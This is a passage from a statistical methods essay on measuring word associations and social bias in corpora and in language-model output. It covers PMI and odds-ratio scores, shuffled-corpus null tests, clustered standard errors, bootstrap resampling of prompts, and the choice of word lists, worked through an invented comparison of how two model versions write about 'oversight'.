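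The score runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a completely stereotyped pairing and 0 for no stereotyping. Bai and colleagues vary the wording and the order of the labels and words, and average over many runs. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities words and two science words, and gave "boy" the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models, pairings were stereotyped on average for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

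This formula is ΔP under another name. All of Ben's words come from one set or the other, so his office share is one minus his wedding share, and the score equals the wedding share of Julia's words minus the wedding share of Ben's. As a result, a general preference for one label has no effect. If a model gives Ben 80% of the words from both sets, perhaps because his name is more common, the score is still zero. (If it gives Ben everything, Julia's share is 0/0 and the score is undefined.)

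One of the paper's examples uses a different denominator from the printed formula. With seven words in each set, Julia receives three of the wedding words and Ben six of the office words. Bai and colleagues divide each count by the size of the set, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The printed formula divides by the number of words each label received, four for Julia and ten for Ben, which gives 0.35. The two calculations are the two directions of ΔP, and they agree when the model splits the words evenly between the labels. Anyone comparing scores across papers needs to know which one the researchers used.

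Unlike the co-occurrence measures in the earlier sections, the test uses no window or running text, and the model has to choose a label for every word, even if it would never put the two together unprompted. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), psychologists have long disagreed about what the Implicit Association Test captures in humans, and on one view it reflects statistical regularities in people's surroundings rather than deep-seated prejudice. Simple models built only from co-occurrence counts reproduce many of the human results, which supports that view. Bai and colleagues also tested the separate question of whether a model's pairings predict its decisions.

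### What researchers still use

The adjective lists date from the early 2020s, and the small recurrent networks on which Bordia and Bowman tested their score are older. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) applied the same score to German text from eight newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They used the whole answer as the window and grouped answers by the gender of the person in the prompt. Football words were more typical of answers about men, and words about art and fashion were more typical of answers about women. They kept any word that occurred at least twice and then looked at the most extreme scores, which favours rare words for the same reasons that PMI is unreliable at low counts. They also found that some first names in the prompts, such as Greta, led models to write about well-known people, which affected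 the scores for reasons unrelated to gender.

*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes WEAT and both HELM scores in a toolkit for measuring bias. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), lists WEAT, demographic representation and the co-occurrence score among current methods.

The pairing test is the most actively studied of the three kinds. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists word association, generated text and decisions as the three main ways to study implicit bias in models. *Could you be wrong* (2025), which calls the instrument the LLM Word Association Test, reports that when ChatGPT was asked after the pairing how it might be wrong, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own answer. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), the models showed no bias when asked directly,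 but in most cases they assigned more of the negative words to the label "transgender" than to "cisgender".

### The PMI-based bias score

A simpler count-based score has a cleaner derivation. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define the bias of a word x between two word lists A and B as the difference between two PMI values:

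PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log( P(x, A) / (P(x) P(A)) ) − log( P(x, B) / (P(x) P(B)) ).

Since P(x, A) / P(A) is the probability of x near a word from A, written P(x | A), this becomes

log( P(x | A) / P(x) ) − log( P(x | B) / P(x) ) = log( P(x | A) / P(x | B) ).

The overall frequency of x cancels. The frequencies of the two lists also cancel, because each probability is a share of the words near one list. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" scores 1.316 when A is the female words and B is the male words. The exponential of 1.316 is 3.7, so "nurse" is 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

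The counts form a 2×2 table with one row for words near A and one for words near B, and columns for x and for all other words. P(x | A) is x's count in the first row divided by the row total. If x is a small part of each row, the row total nearly equals the count of all other words, so the ratio P(x | A)/P(x | B) nearly equals the odds ratio. The log odds ratio has a known standard error, which for a rare x reduces to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the counts of x near A and near B. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

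The same formula can compare two versions of a model if "near A" and "near B" become "near 'oversight' in version A" and "near 'oversight' in version B". In the variant of the example with 180 joint sentences in version B, the rates are 10% and 15%, the ratio is 1.5, and the interval runs from 1.06 to 2.11. The interval barely excludes 1, the ratio for no change, and this result assumes that sentences are independent.

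Valentini and colleagues also tested the score against American census data. Across occupations, its correlation with the percentage of women was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for each of two vector-based scores. Count-based and vector-based scores perform about equally well on this test, but they differ when the text contains no association to detect.

### Shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, first noticed that vector-based gender scores followed word frequency. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tended to score as male and rarer words as female. This could have reflected English usage, since common words may appear more often in male contexts.

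Researchers shuffled the 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words, moving every word to a random position. They did this five times, trained vectors on each shuffled corpus, and averaged each word's five scores. Shuffling leaves each word's frequency unchanged but removes all association. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", except by chance, so a valid score should be about zero for every word.

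With both Word2Vec and GloVe vectors, the average male bias score rose with word frequency, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. GloVe also scored rare words as female-biased. This is probably because vectors encode how common a word is as well as how people use it. Wikipedia contains "he" 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, so the vector of a very common word resembles that of "he" partly because both words are common.

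The PMI-based score showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it skewed slightly male at all frequencies. Noise in small counts can't explain a skew that persists in common words. It makes the logarithm of a count too low on average, which would skew the score male because counts near female words are smaller, but this error fades as words get more common. The skew is small, but it would matter to a researcher interpreting a small male bias in real text.

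The same test can be applied to other count-based scores by calculation. The words in Valentini and colleagues' male list occur 24.8 million times in Wikipedia and those in their female list 8.4 million times, a ratio of 2.96. The table gives the scores of a word with no association with either list. The first four rows follow from the formulas, and the last two are the experimental results.

| Score | Result for an unrelated word in shuffled Wikipedia |
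|---|---|
| Raw log ratio of counts | 1.09 towards male |
| Log ratio normalised for mentions of each gender | 0 |
| Bordia and Bowman's formula as printed | 1.09 towards female |
| HELM's stereotypical associations | 75% male, 25% female |
| PMI-based score | close to 0, with a slight male skew |
| Vector-based scores | male for common words; for rare words, female with GloVe and slightly male with Word2Vec |

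### Rare names and common keywords

A frequency error of this kind can produce a convincing social finding. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and trained word vectors for each area. They then used WEAT to measure how much closer Black names were than white names to unpleasant words. The scores correlated with five measures of racial animus, including local results on the Implicit Association Test (0.23), and all five correlations remained significant after controls for poverty, education, population and region. But three of the correlations had the wrong sign. For instance, areas with more racial resentment in surveys had *less* anti-Black bias according to WEAT.

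Van Loon and colleagues then also controlled for the share of Black names among all the names counted, and none of the five relationships remained significant. Positive words are generally more common than negative ones, and vectors tend to group words by frequency, so rare names end up closer to negative words. People tweet Black names less often where fewer Black people live, which raises the bias measured by WEAT there. Van Loon and colleagues call the bias they detected a complete artefact. Their regressions support this well for four of the measures, whose coefficients fell by more than half. The coefficient for residential segregation only went from −0.19 to −0.12, and its loss of significance doesn't show that the relationship disappeared. The result from the shuffled Wikipedia is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists, because only frequency was left to explain it.

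The frequency error would probably favour version B of the assistant, because its text mentions "oversight" three times as often as the other version's. This would tend to move the word's vector towards common, positive words, so B would seem friendlier to oversight even if its sentences about it were no friendlier.

Scores based on a model's own probabilities can also reflect word frequency. StereoSet tests models that fill in blanks. It pairs a sentence such as "The male is ___" with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word, and counts how often the model gives the stereotypical one a higher probability. Its designers treat 50% as unbiased. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, compared the model's preferences with the frequencies of the two words in Google Books. The correlation was 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28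 for professions. Word frequency therefore accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation in preferences, which is still too much to ignore.

In their other, more damaging experiment, they swapped the group in each sentence, so that a sentence about women became one about men, and scored it again with the same two words. The original and swapped scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. Among the sentences that counted as stereotyped, between 30% and 47% scored even higher after the swap. Much of what StereoSet measures is therefore the general probability of particular words, whichever group the sentence is about. Scores were still consistently somewhat lower for the swapped groups, which suggests that some real bias remains. Pikuliak and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the original and swapped scores, which removes the word's general probability much as the PMI-based score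 removes P(x).

### Shuffling as a null test

Researchers can test any score computed from a corpus by also computing it on a shuffled copy. Shuffling preserves the corpus's length, vocabulary and word counts but leaves only chance associations, so researchers know the right answer in advance. They almost never know it for real text, where nobody can say how biased the word "nurse" ought to be. They also don't need to understand how the score works, so Valentini and colleagues could detect the error in GloVe without knowing exactly how GloVe produces it.

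To compare two versions of a model, she would shuffle each version's corpus separately and compute the score on both. If the shuffled corpora's scores differ by more than chance allows, word frequency alone can produce a difference between the scores of the original corpora. Kaplan's null test can't detect this error because it compares two samples from one model. Both samples have nearly the same word frequencies, so the error is the same in each and cancels.

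Some faulty scores still pass the shuffle test. Suppose that no sentence in the oversight example contains more than one negative word or more than one mention of oversight. After shuffling, the expected joint counts fall to their chance values, 20 for A and 60 for B. PMI and the log odds ratio are then about zero in both versions, as they should be, while logDice fails because it is 6.9 for A and 8.3 for B. G² and the t-score pass, averaging about 1 and about 0 respectively in both versions. Yet on the unshuffled text both rose steeply from A to B, although the rate of negative words near "oversight" did not change. They pass because frequency magnifies these two scores only when the words are associated, and shuffling removes the association.

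To catch that error, the researcher can randomly delete two-thirds of B's sentences about oversight, leaving 400, as many as A has, and recompute the scores. PMI and the log odds ratio should hardly change. G² drops from about 50 to about 17, close to its value for A.

The LLM Word Association Test has no corpus to shuffle, but the swapped sentences of Pikuliak and colleagues suggest a substitute. A researcher can give the model two labels from the same group, such as two equally common women's names, and measure how far the scores are from zero. She can then repeat the test with a common and a rare name from that group. If the model assigns the pleasant words to the common name, part of any difference between groups may come from how often their names appear in print.

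## Sampling variance in generated text

A score with no frequency error still changes from one sample to the next. In the variant of the example where version B has 180 joint sentences, the rate of negative words near "oversight" was 1.5 times A's, and the interval around that ratio barely excluded "no change". Even that interval was calculated as if every sentence were an independent draw, but sentences from a language model are not independent. The second premise is that the score changed more than it would from resampling an unchanged model, so the researcher needs to know how much an unchanged model's score varies.

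### Where the variation comes from

A model draws its tokens at random, so its scores vary even on a fixed set of prompts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two runs of the same model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two competing models. The choice of prompts adds to this variation, because another equally reasonable set would have produced other answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total as a sum:

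total variance = variance between prompts + average variance among answers to the same prompt.

Taking more answers to each prompt shrinks only the last term, which comes from variation among answers to the same prompt. Rerunning the same prompts any number of times doesn't reveal the variance between prompts.

Wang measured both terms on tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, the variation among answers to each question was usually the larger term. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different if the models answer different questions once each. This threshold falls to 8 points if both models answer the same questions, and to between 2 and 4 if their scores are also averaged over many answers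 per question. For word counts, the variance between prompts could easily be the larger term, because a prompt about AI policy can produce ten mentions of oversight and a prompt about cooking none.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how many answers per question are worth collecting. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions. Miller advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how far sampling strays from the most likely token. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can also turn variation among answers into variation between questions, which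 averaging more answers can't remove.

Sentences within one answer also tend to resemble each other. Each token depends on the text before it, so an answer that begins by criticising oversight will probably go on criticising it. Five negative sentences from that answer are therefore weaker evidence than five from separate answers.

### Kilgarriff's objection to significance tests

Corpus linguists met the same problem in human text. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (2005), Adam Kilgarriff argued that significance tests are rarely useful for finding associations in large corpora. These tests check whether the data are compatible with a null hypothesis, here that two things are unrelated. Because people choose words for a purpose, the null hypothesis is never exactly true of language, and with enough text the test will reject it. Kilgarriff compares this to testing whether shoppers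 who buy cat food also buy shoe polish. A thousand shopping trips will show no correlation, but a billion will probably show an uninteresting one, perhaps because people buy both on Saturdays.

He randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two equal halves. For each word, he then calculated its contribution to a chi-squared test (roughly, the squared gap between observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count). If words fell into the two halves independently, this contribution would average 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 even for some 41,000 rare words. By the usual standard, most of the common words differed significantly between the two halves, although both came from the same collection.

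The experiment doesn't quite support the paper's title, because Kilgarriff assigned whole texts at random, so the two halves were samples from one population of texts. The test went wrong because it treated words, not texts, as the units sampled. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*. They agree with Kilgarriff that words are not independent, but argue that a test can count each text as one observation.

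Kilgarriff's point about sample size still holds after that repair. Versions A and B have different weights, so the rate of almost any word near "oversight" will differ a little between them, and a large enough sample will detect the difference. Stefan Gries replied in 2005 that linguists should look at effect sizes and confidence intervals, which show how large the difference is and how precisely the data determine it. If the interval for the ratio of B's odds ratio to A's runs from 1.01 to 1.03, the change is real but almost certainly too small to matter. Kilgarriff himself cites evidence that supports looking at effect size: when researchers extracted the grammatical patterns of verbs from a corpus, a simple cut-off on relative frequency worked better than either of two significance tests.

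Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance*, argues that linguists should abandon significance tests because a collection of naturally occurring texts doesn't meet the assumptions for drawing conclusions about a whole language. This objection mostly doesn't apply to text from a model, because the software draws each answer at random from a well-defined population, namely all the answers that this version would give to these prompts. It still applies to the choice of prompts, unless the researcher draws them at random from a larger pool, such as a log of real conversations.

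### The standard error in the oversight example

The log odds ratio has the standard error √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where the letters are the four cells of the 2×2 table. This formula assumes that sentences are independent. For the original example it gives

A: √(1/40 + 1/360 + 1/4,960 + 1/94,640) = 0.167
B: √(1/120 + 1/1,080 + 1/4,880 + 1/93,920) = 0.097.

Almost nine-tenths of A's variance comes from the term 1/40. The researcher has 100,000 sentences, but her precision depends mostly on the forty that contain both words, so adding text about other subjects would hardly improve it.

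The standard error of the difference between the two log odds ratios is √(0.167² + 0.097²), or 0.194. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.38, and exponentiating gives 1.46. B's odds ratio must therefore be about 1.46 times A's for an increase to be detectable at the 95% level. In the original example it is 1.01 times A's, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.47. This result is consistent with no change, but also with a rise of nearly half or a fall of nearly a third.

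With 180 joint sentences in B, the ratio of the odds ratios is 1.62, with an interval from 1.13 to 2.34. The interval excludes 1, so on these figures the association has changed. The ratio of the odds ratios is larger than the 1.5 ratio between the two rates because odds grow faster than percentages.

### Forty answers or two

The formula uses only the four totals, so it gives the same error whether A's forty joint sentences come from forty answers or from two. Gries notes in a footnote that the observations in such tables are not independent, and that no traditional association measure accounts for this.

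Suppose that A's corpus consists of 5,000 answers, and that we draw 5,000 answers from it at random, with replacement, many times. If forty answers contain one joint sentence each, nearly all of the new corpora will have between about 28 and 53 joint sentences. If two answers contain twenty each, the count will be a multiple of twenty, from 0 to about 100, and roughly one new corpus in seven will have no joint sentences. Forty co-occurrences in forty answers are therefore much better evidence of a general habit than forty in two answers, which could be due to chance.

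Lijffijt and colleagues give a real case that is nearly as extreme. In the fiction of the British National Corpus, male authors use the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times, although women wrote somewhat more of the text. The name occurs in only five of the 409 texts, and all 408 male uses come from a single one. The chi-squared test and G² both give p < 0.0001 for the difference between male and female authors, but a test that resamples whole texts gives p = 0.78. Lijffijt and colleagues also found that the error in chi-squared and G² varies with how unevenly a word is spread across texts, not only with how common it is. A stricter cut-off therefore doesn't solve the problem, because these tests rank words in the wrong order.

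For less extreme clustering, survey statisticians use a simple correction. If each answer contains m sentences about oversight, and the correlation between two such sentences in the same answer is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation measures how similar sentences from the same answer are in whether they contain a negative word. It is 0 if the sentences are independent and 1 if, in each answer, either all of them or none of them contain one. With five mentions per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so A's 400 sentences about oversight carry as much information as about 180 independent ones.

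| | Independent sentences | Five mentions per answer, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for A | 0.167 | 0.248 |
| Standard error for B | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Ratio of odds ratios needed at the 95% level | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| Interval if B has 180 joint sentences | 1.13 to 2.34 | 0.94 to 2.79 |

The correction removes the finding about B, because the observed ratio of 1.62 exceeds the uncorrected threshold of 1.46 but not the corrected one of 1.76. Longer answers would raise the threshold further. If the same sentences came from answers with twenty mentions each, the factor would be 6.7 and the required ratio about 2.67.

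The correlation of 0.3 is invented but plausible. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions, on three tests he ran on Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages; and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. If the groups within each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. These correlations are for right and wrong answers, not vocabulary, so a researcher should estimate the correlation from her own data.

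### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It treats the sample as the population, draws new samples from it and measures how much the score varies. The units drawn must be independent of each other. Words and sentences aren't independent, and neither are answers to the same prompt. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and therefore resamples whole questions.

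1. Give both versions the same prompts and keep each prompt's answers together.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. A prompt drawn twice counts twice, and each draw brings all the answers from both versions.
3. Build the two 2×2 tables from those answers and calculate the difference between the log odds ratios.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

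Drawing A's and B's answers to each prompt together preserves the benefit of using the same prompts for both. A prompt about a badly run laboratory will lead both versions to write more negative sentences, and much of this effect cancels in the difference between them. Miller calls this pairing a "free" reduction in variance.

*Bootstrap Test*, the documentation for software implementing Lijffijt and colleagues' test, suggests 9,999 resamples. With N resamples, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(N + 1). The documentation also notes that dividing a word's count by the number of opportunities for it to occur is often better than dividing by the length of the text. For the researcher, that would mean dividing by the number of sentences about oversight.

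A permutation test is closely related to the bootstrap. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, randomly reassigns whole documents between the two corpora to show how large a score becomes when the labels mean nothing. The method works with practically any score. With paired prompts, the researcher would toss a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swap the labels A and B on its answers. This tests whether the versions differ at all, while the bootstrap also shows how large the difference might be.

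Neither method can make up for a shortage of prompts, because five thousand answers to twenty prompts are still twenty independent units. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for error bars are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred data points. A's 400 sentences about oversight come from only 80 answers, at five mentions per answer, so even the corrected interval in the table is rough.

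### Hundreds of collocates at once

So far the researcher has tested one node word against one list. Many studies instead compare every collocate and report those that changed most. If she tests 500 collocates at the 95% level and none has changed, about 25 will appear to have changed by chance. She could easily pick a few hostile-sounding ones and present them as convincing evidence of a value shift.

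The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 500 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0001, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.89. For a collocate with the same counts as the negative list, the required ratio of odds ratios rises from 1.46 to 2.12, or to 3.06 with clustering. Most individual words are much rarer than the whole list, so they would need an even larger change.

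The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Valentini and colleagues applied to their occupation words, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/500, and reports that collocate and all those ranked before it. If the last is the fortieth, with a p-value of at most 0.004, she reports forty collocates and should expect about two of them to be false.

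Gries considers this kind of correction part of the answer to Kilgarriff. In a 2010 message, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, he wrote that p-values corrected for multiple testing "sometimes do *exactly* what they're supposed to do". But the correction assumes that the uncorrected p-values are accurate. If clustering multiplies the variance by 2.2 and the researcher ignores it, 500 tests of an unchanged model will produce about 93 false findings instead of 25. About four will remain significant even after the Bonferroni correction, when only one in twenty such studies should have any. Reporting effect sizes doesn't solve the problem, because they too may be inflated when data points depend on each other, as Gries warned later the same day.

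### Error bars in model evaluation

Published evaluations often leave out some of this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ordinary standard errors with errors that also account for the choice of prompt wording, temperature and judge (the model that grades the answers). In the May 2026 version, the ordinary errors were 40–60% too small. A later version reports a shortfall of 53–70% in its applications to safety and ideology.

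These percentages don't carry over directly to word counts. In Messing's safety example, 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular answers and only about 4% from the wording of the prompt. Co-occurrence measures have the advantage of needing no judge, since a program that counts words gives the same count for the same text every time, although choosing the word list still takes judgement.

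Another of Messing's results applies to any measure. He used judge models to score up to 2,000 pairs of chatbot answers and checked how often a nominal 95% interval, based on one judge and one prompt, contained the average over all judges and prompts. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differed slightly from the overall average. A researcher who collects a million sentences with one prompt template also risks getting a narrow interval that misses the average across templates.

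Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### What the second premise requires

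To support the second premise, the researcher needs an interval for the change in the log odds ratio, computed by resampling whole prompts and adjusted for the number of collocates she tested. Because A and B are different models, the interval will exclude zero if the corpus is large enough. She should therefore decide before looking at the data what the smallest change that matters would be, and check whether the interval lies beyond it. She can test the procedure by comparing A with itself, as in Kaplan's null test, where it should report a change in only about one comparison in twenty.

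With five mentions per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the variant with 180 joint sentences doesn't show a statistically significant difference between the versions. The interval for its odds ratio, 0.94 to 2.79, includes no change, but it also includes a near tripling of the odds, so the researcher can't report that the versions are alike. If the true ratio is 1.62, she would need about two and a half times as many answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

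## The choice of words to count

Resampling prompts shows how much a score varies for one node word, one negative list and one window. The researcher chose all three before counting, and another researcher might have chosen differently. The third premise is that the result would hold under other reasonable choices.

### Word forms and lemmas

A lemma is a dictionary headword, such as "oversee". Its word forms are the spellings that occur in text, such as "oversees", "overseeing" and "overseen". Software can count each form separately or merge them.

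John Sinclair questioned merging a word's forms into one lemma in the 1960s, when his corpus held only 135,000 words of spoken English. *The Search for Units of Meaning* (Stubbs, 2008) reports that his team found one form of a lemma to be regularly much more frequent than the others, which casts doubt on the lemma as a unit of language. *The Language Iceberg* (Stewart, 2022) collects later evidence that the forms also occur with different words. "Blue" and "brown" occur with "eyes" rather than "eye", which appears mostly in expressions about looking and judging. "Facing" tends to occur near words for physical position, such as "stood" and "sat", and "faced" near words for problems. When Michael Stubbs compared the twenty most frequent collocates of "seek" with those of "seeks", the two lists shared only "professional". Some of that difference comes from lonely hearts ads, where "seeks" is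 common, and might disappear in a corpus without them.

These differences can produce an apparent shift between two versions of a model, A and B. Suppose that, in both versions, 30% of the sentences with "faced" and 5% of those with "facing" contain a negative word. If A uses the two forms equally often, the combined rate is 17.5%. If B writes more stories in the past tense and uses "faced" three times as often as "facing", the combined rate is 23.75%, even though the rate for each form is the same as in A.

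The argument for merging word forms is that counting them separately wastes data and hides real connections. *Family collocation* objects that some approaches treat "satisfactory conclusion", "satisfactory conclusions" and "unsatisfactory conclusion" as unrelated, although speakers probably connect them. It therefore groups whole word families, which are broader than lemmas. In *Sequence and Order*, Stubbs (2013) gives six phrases that pair "dark" with "night". A search for those exact forms finds only "a dark night in October". A search by lemma also finds "the darkest of nights" and "the nights grew darker and colder", but only a search by word family finds "the darkness of the long winter night". Stubbs points out that J. R. Firth, who made this pair famous, never explained which of these count as the same collocation.

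Merging also makes estimates more precise. If forty joint sentences are spread evenly over four forms, each form has ten, and the standard error of its log odds ratio is at least √(1/10), or 0.32. For the merged lemma, it is at least √(1/40), or 0.16. The researcher can keep most of this precision and avoid the problem of "faced" and "facing" by comparing the versions one form at a time and then averaging the differences. A change in the mix of forms then doesn't affect the result.

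### Two senses of "oversight"

The count in the original example included only sentences about supervising AI systems. A program that searches for the string "oversight" also counts sentences where the word means a careless omission.

Suppose B apologises for its errors more often than A, in sentences such as "That was an oversight on my part", and the negative list includes words like "error" and "unfortunately". The figures below are invented.

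| Sentences with a negative word | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| "Oversight" as supervision | 40 of 400 (10%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) |
| "Oversight" as a mistake | 12 of 20 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Every "oversight" | 52 of 420 (12.4%) | 240 of 1,400 (17.1%) |

Neither sense has changed, but the combined rate has risen by more than a third. If each version again has 5,000 negative sentences, B's odds ratio is 1.51 times A's, with an interval from 1.09 to 2.09 if the sentences are independent. B looks more hostile to oversight because it apologises more. Collecting more text would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

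Simple rules remove some of the unwanted sentences. The plural "oversights" nearly always means mistakes, which is a reason to count it separately from the singular. "An oversight" usually means a mistake too, but a rule that drops it would also drop "an oversight board". Sinclair's team proposed that collocates could separate a word's meanings automatically, and "committee" and "apologise" would be good clues. But software that treats negative words as signs of the "mistake" sense will throw out hostile sentences about supervision, which are the ones the researcher is looking for. It is safer to label a few hundred sentences from each version by hand, without knowing which version produced them, and to check any automatic rule against those labels.

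### A model that changes its vocabulary

A model can also keep writing about supervision but use a different word for it. In another invented example, each version writes 600 sentences about supervising AI systems. A uses "oversight" in 400 of them (40 with a negative word) and "monitoring" in 200 (20 negative). B uses "oversight" mostly for scandals in which supervision failed, so it uses that word in only 200 sentences (40 negative) and "monitoring" in the other 400 (20 negative). The negative rate doubles from 10% to 20% near "oversight" and halves from 10% to 5% near "monitoring", but the rate across all 600 sentences is 10% in both versions.

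If B switched entirely to "review", its sentences about supervision would no longer be counted, and the score would be undefined however friendly or hostile those sentences were.

Counting synonyms together solves this problem but also picks up sentences about other subjects. "Review" adds book reviews and code reviews, and "monitoring" adds heart monitors. "Surveillance" is a harder choice because critics of supervision are more likely than its supporters to use the word. Leaving it out could hide a real change in attitude, but including it could add many sentences about cameras and police. The researcher can measure both kinds of error by reading a random sample of answers and recording which sentences about supervision the word list misses and which unrelated sentences it wrongly includes.

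### Where word lists come from

A seed list is a set of words that stands for a group, a topic or a value, such as the negative list in the oversight example. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words came from. Many of the papers took their words from more than one source.

| Source of the words | Papers, out of 18 | Main risk, according to Antoniak and Mimno |
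|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a corpus | 7 | Unsuitable words slip in unless someone cleans the list |
| Earlier bias research | 7 | Frequency and meaning may differ in the new corpus |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Researchers may trust a respected list without checking it |
| Chosen by hand | 5 | The list depends on researchers correcting for their own biases |
| Dictionaries and sentiment lists | 3 | Validation in one domain may not hold in another |
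| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes enter the list |
| Census and similar data | 2 | The data are mostly American and the categories crude |

Some of the lists include words that already carry the association being tested. A list for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether text links women to housework will partly measure whether it links women to mothers. A crowd-sourced list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". A list of unpleasant words contains "cancer", which may occur more often near some groups for medical reasons. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and white Americans, both contain "Harris" and "Robinson".

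The negative list for oversight could have the same fault. "Unsupervised" and "unaccountable" are negative words, but they describe a lack of oversight, so writers who favour oversight will use them often. A list extracted from only one version's text will also contain the negative words that version prefers and miss some of those the other prefers. Drawing the list equally from both versions avoids this second problem.

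Antoniak and Mimno also had trouble finding out which words researchers had used. In one case they could not find the full list, and in several they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment.

### Six lists for "women"

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of list matters, using as an example the question of whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romance novels and 136,000 of history books and biographies. For each genre, they measured the cosine similarity between an average vector for unpleasant words and each of six published lists of female words, repeating the training on 20 resampled versions of each corpus.

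The six lists gave consistent scores for the romance reviews, but their scores for the history and biography reviews varied widely. With some lists, the scholar would find no significant difference between the genres, and with others a much larger one. Scores from a ready-made set of vectors trained on Google News varied similarly.

The lists differ more than one would expect from their shared label. One begins with "woman", "girl", "she" and "mother", another with "lady", "nun", "heroine" and "actress", and a third with "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "librarians". A history of the Reformation will mention nuns in different circumstances from mothers, so some of the variation in scores probably reflects real differences between groups of women. The scores for romance were consistent across lists, so a researcher who had checked her list only on those reviews would have wrongly concluded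 that the choice of words hardly mattered.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from the description because the original code was not public. They confirmed that scores vary greatly between word lists for "female", and they checked the table of sources against all eighteen papers. Some details differed, including the vocabulary sizes, which they could not reproduce. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that, in Wikipedia text, a pair of lists with similar meanings gives a less clear-cut measure of bias. The replication team found the same pattern in Wikipedia and in *New York Times* articles, but it was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the Goodreads reviews.

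These results come from an older kind of word vector, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Such vectors also encode word frequency, as the shuffled Wikipedia showed, so lists with rarer words may score differently for that reason alone. Counts avoid that error but still depend on which words are in the list.

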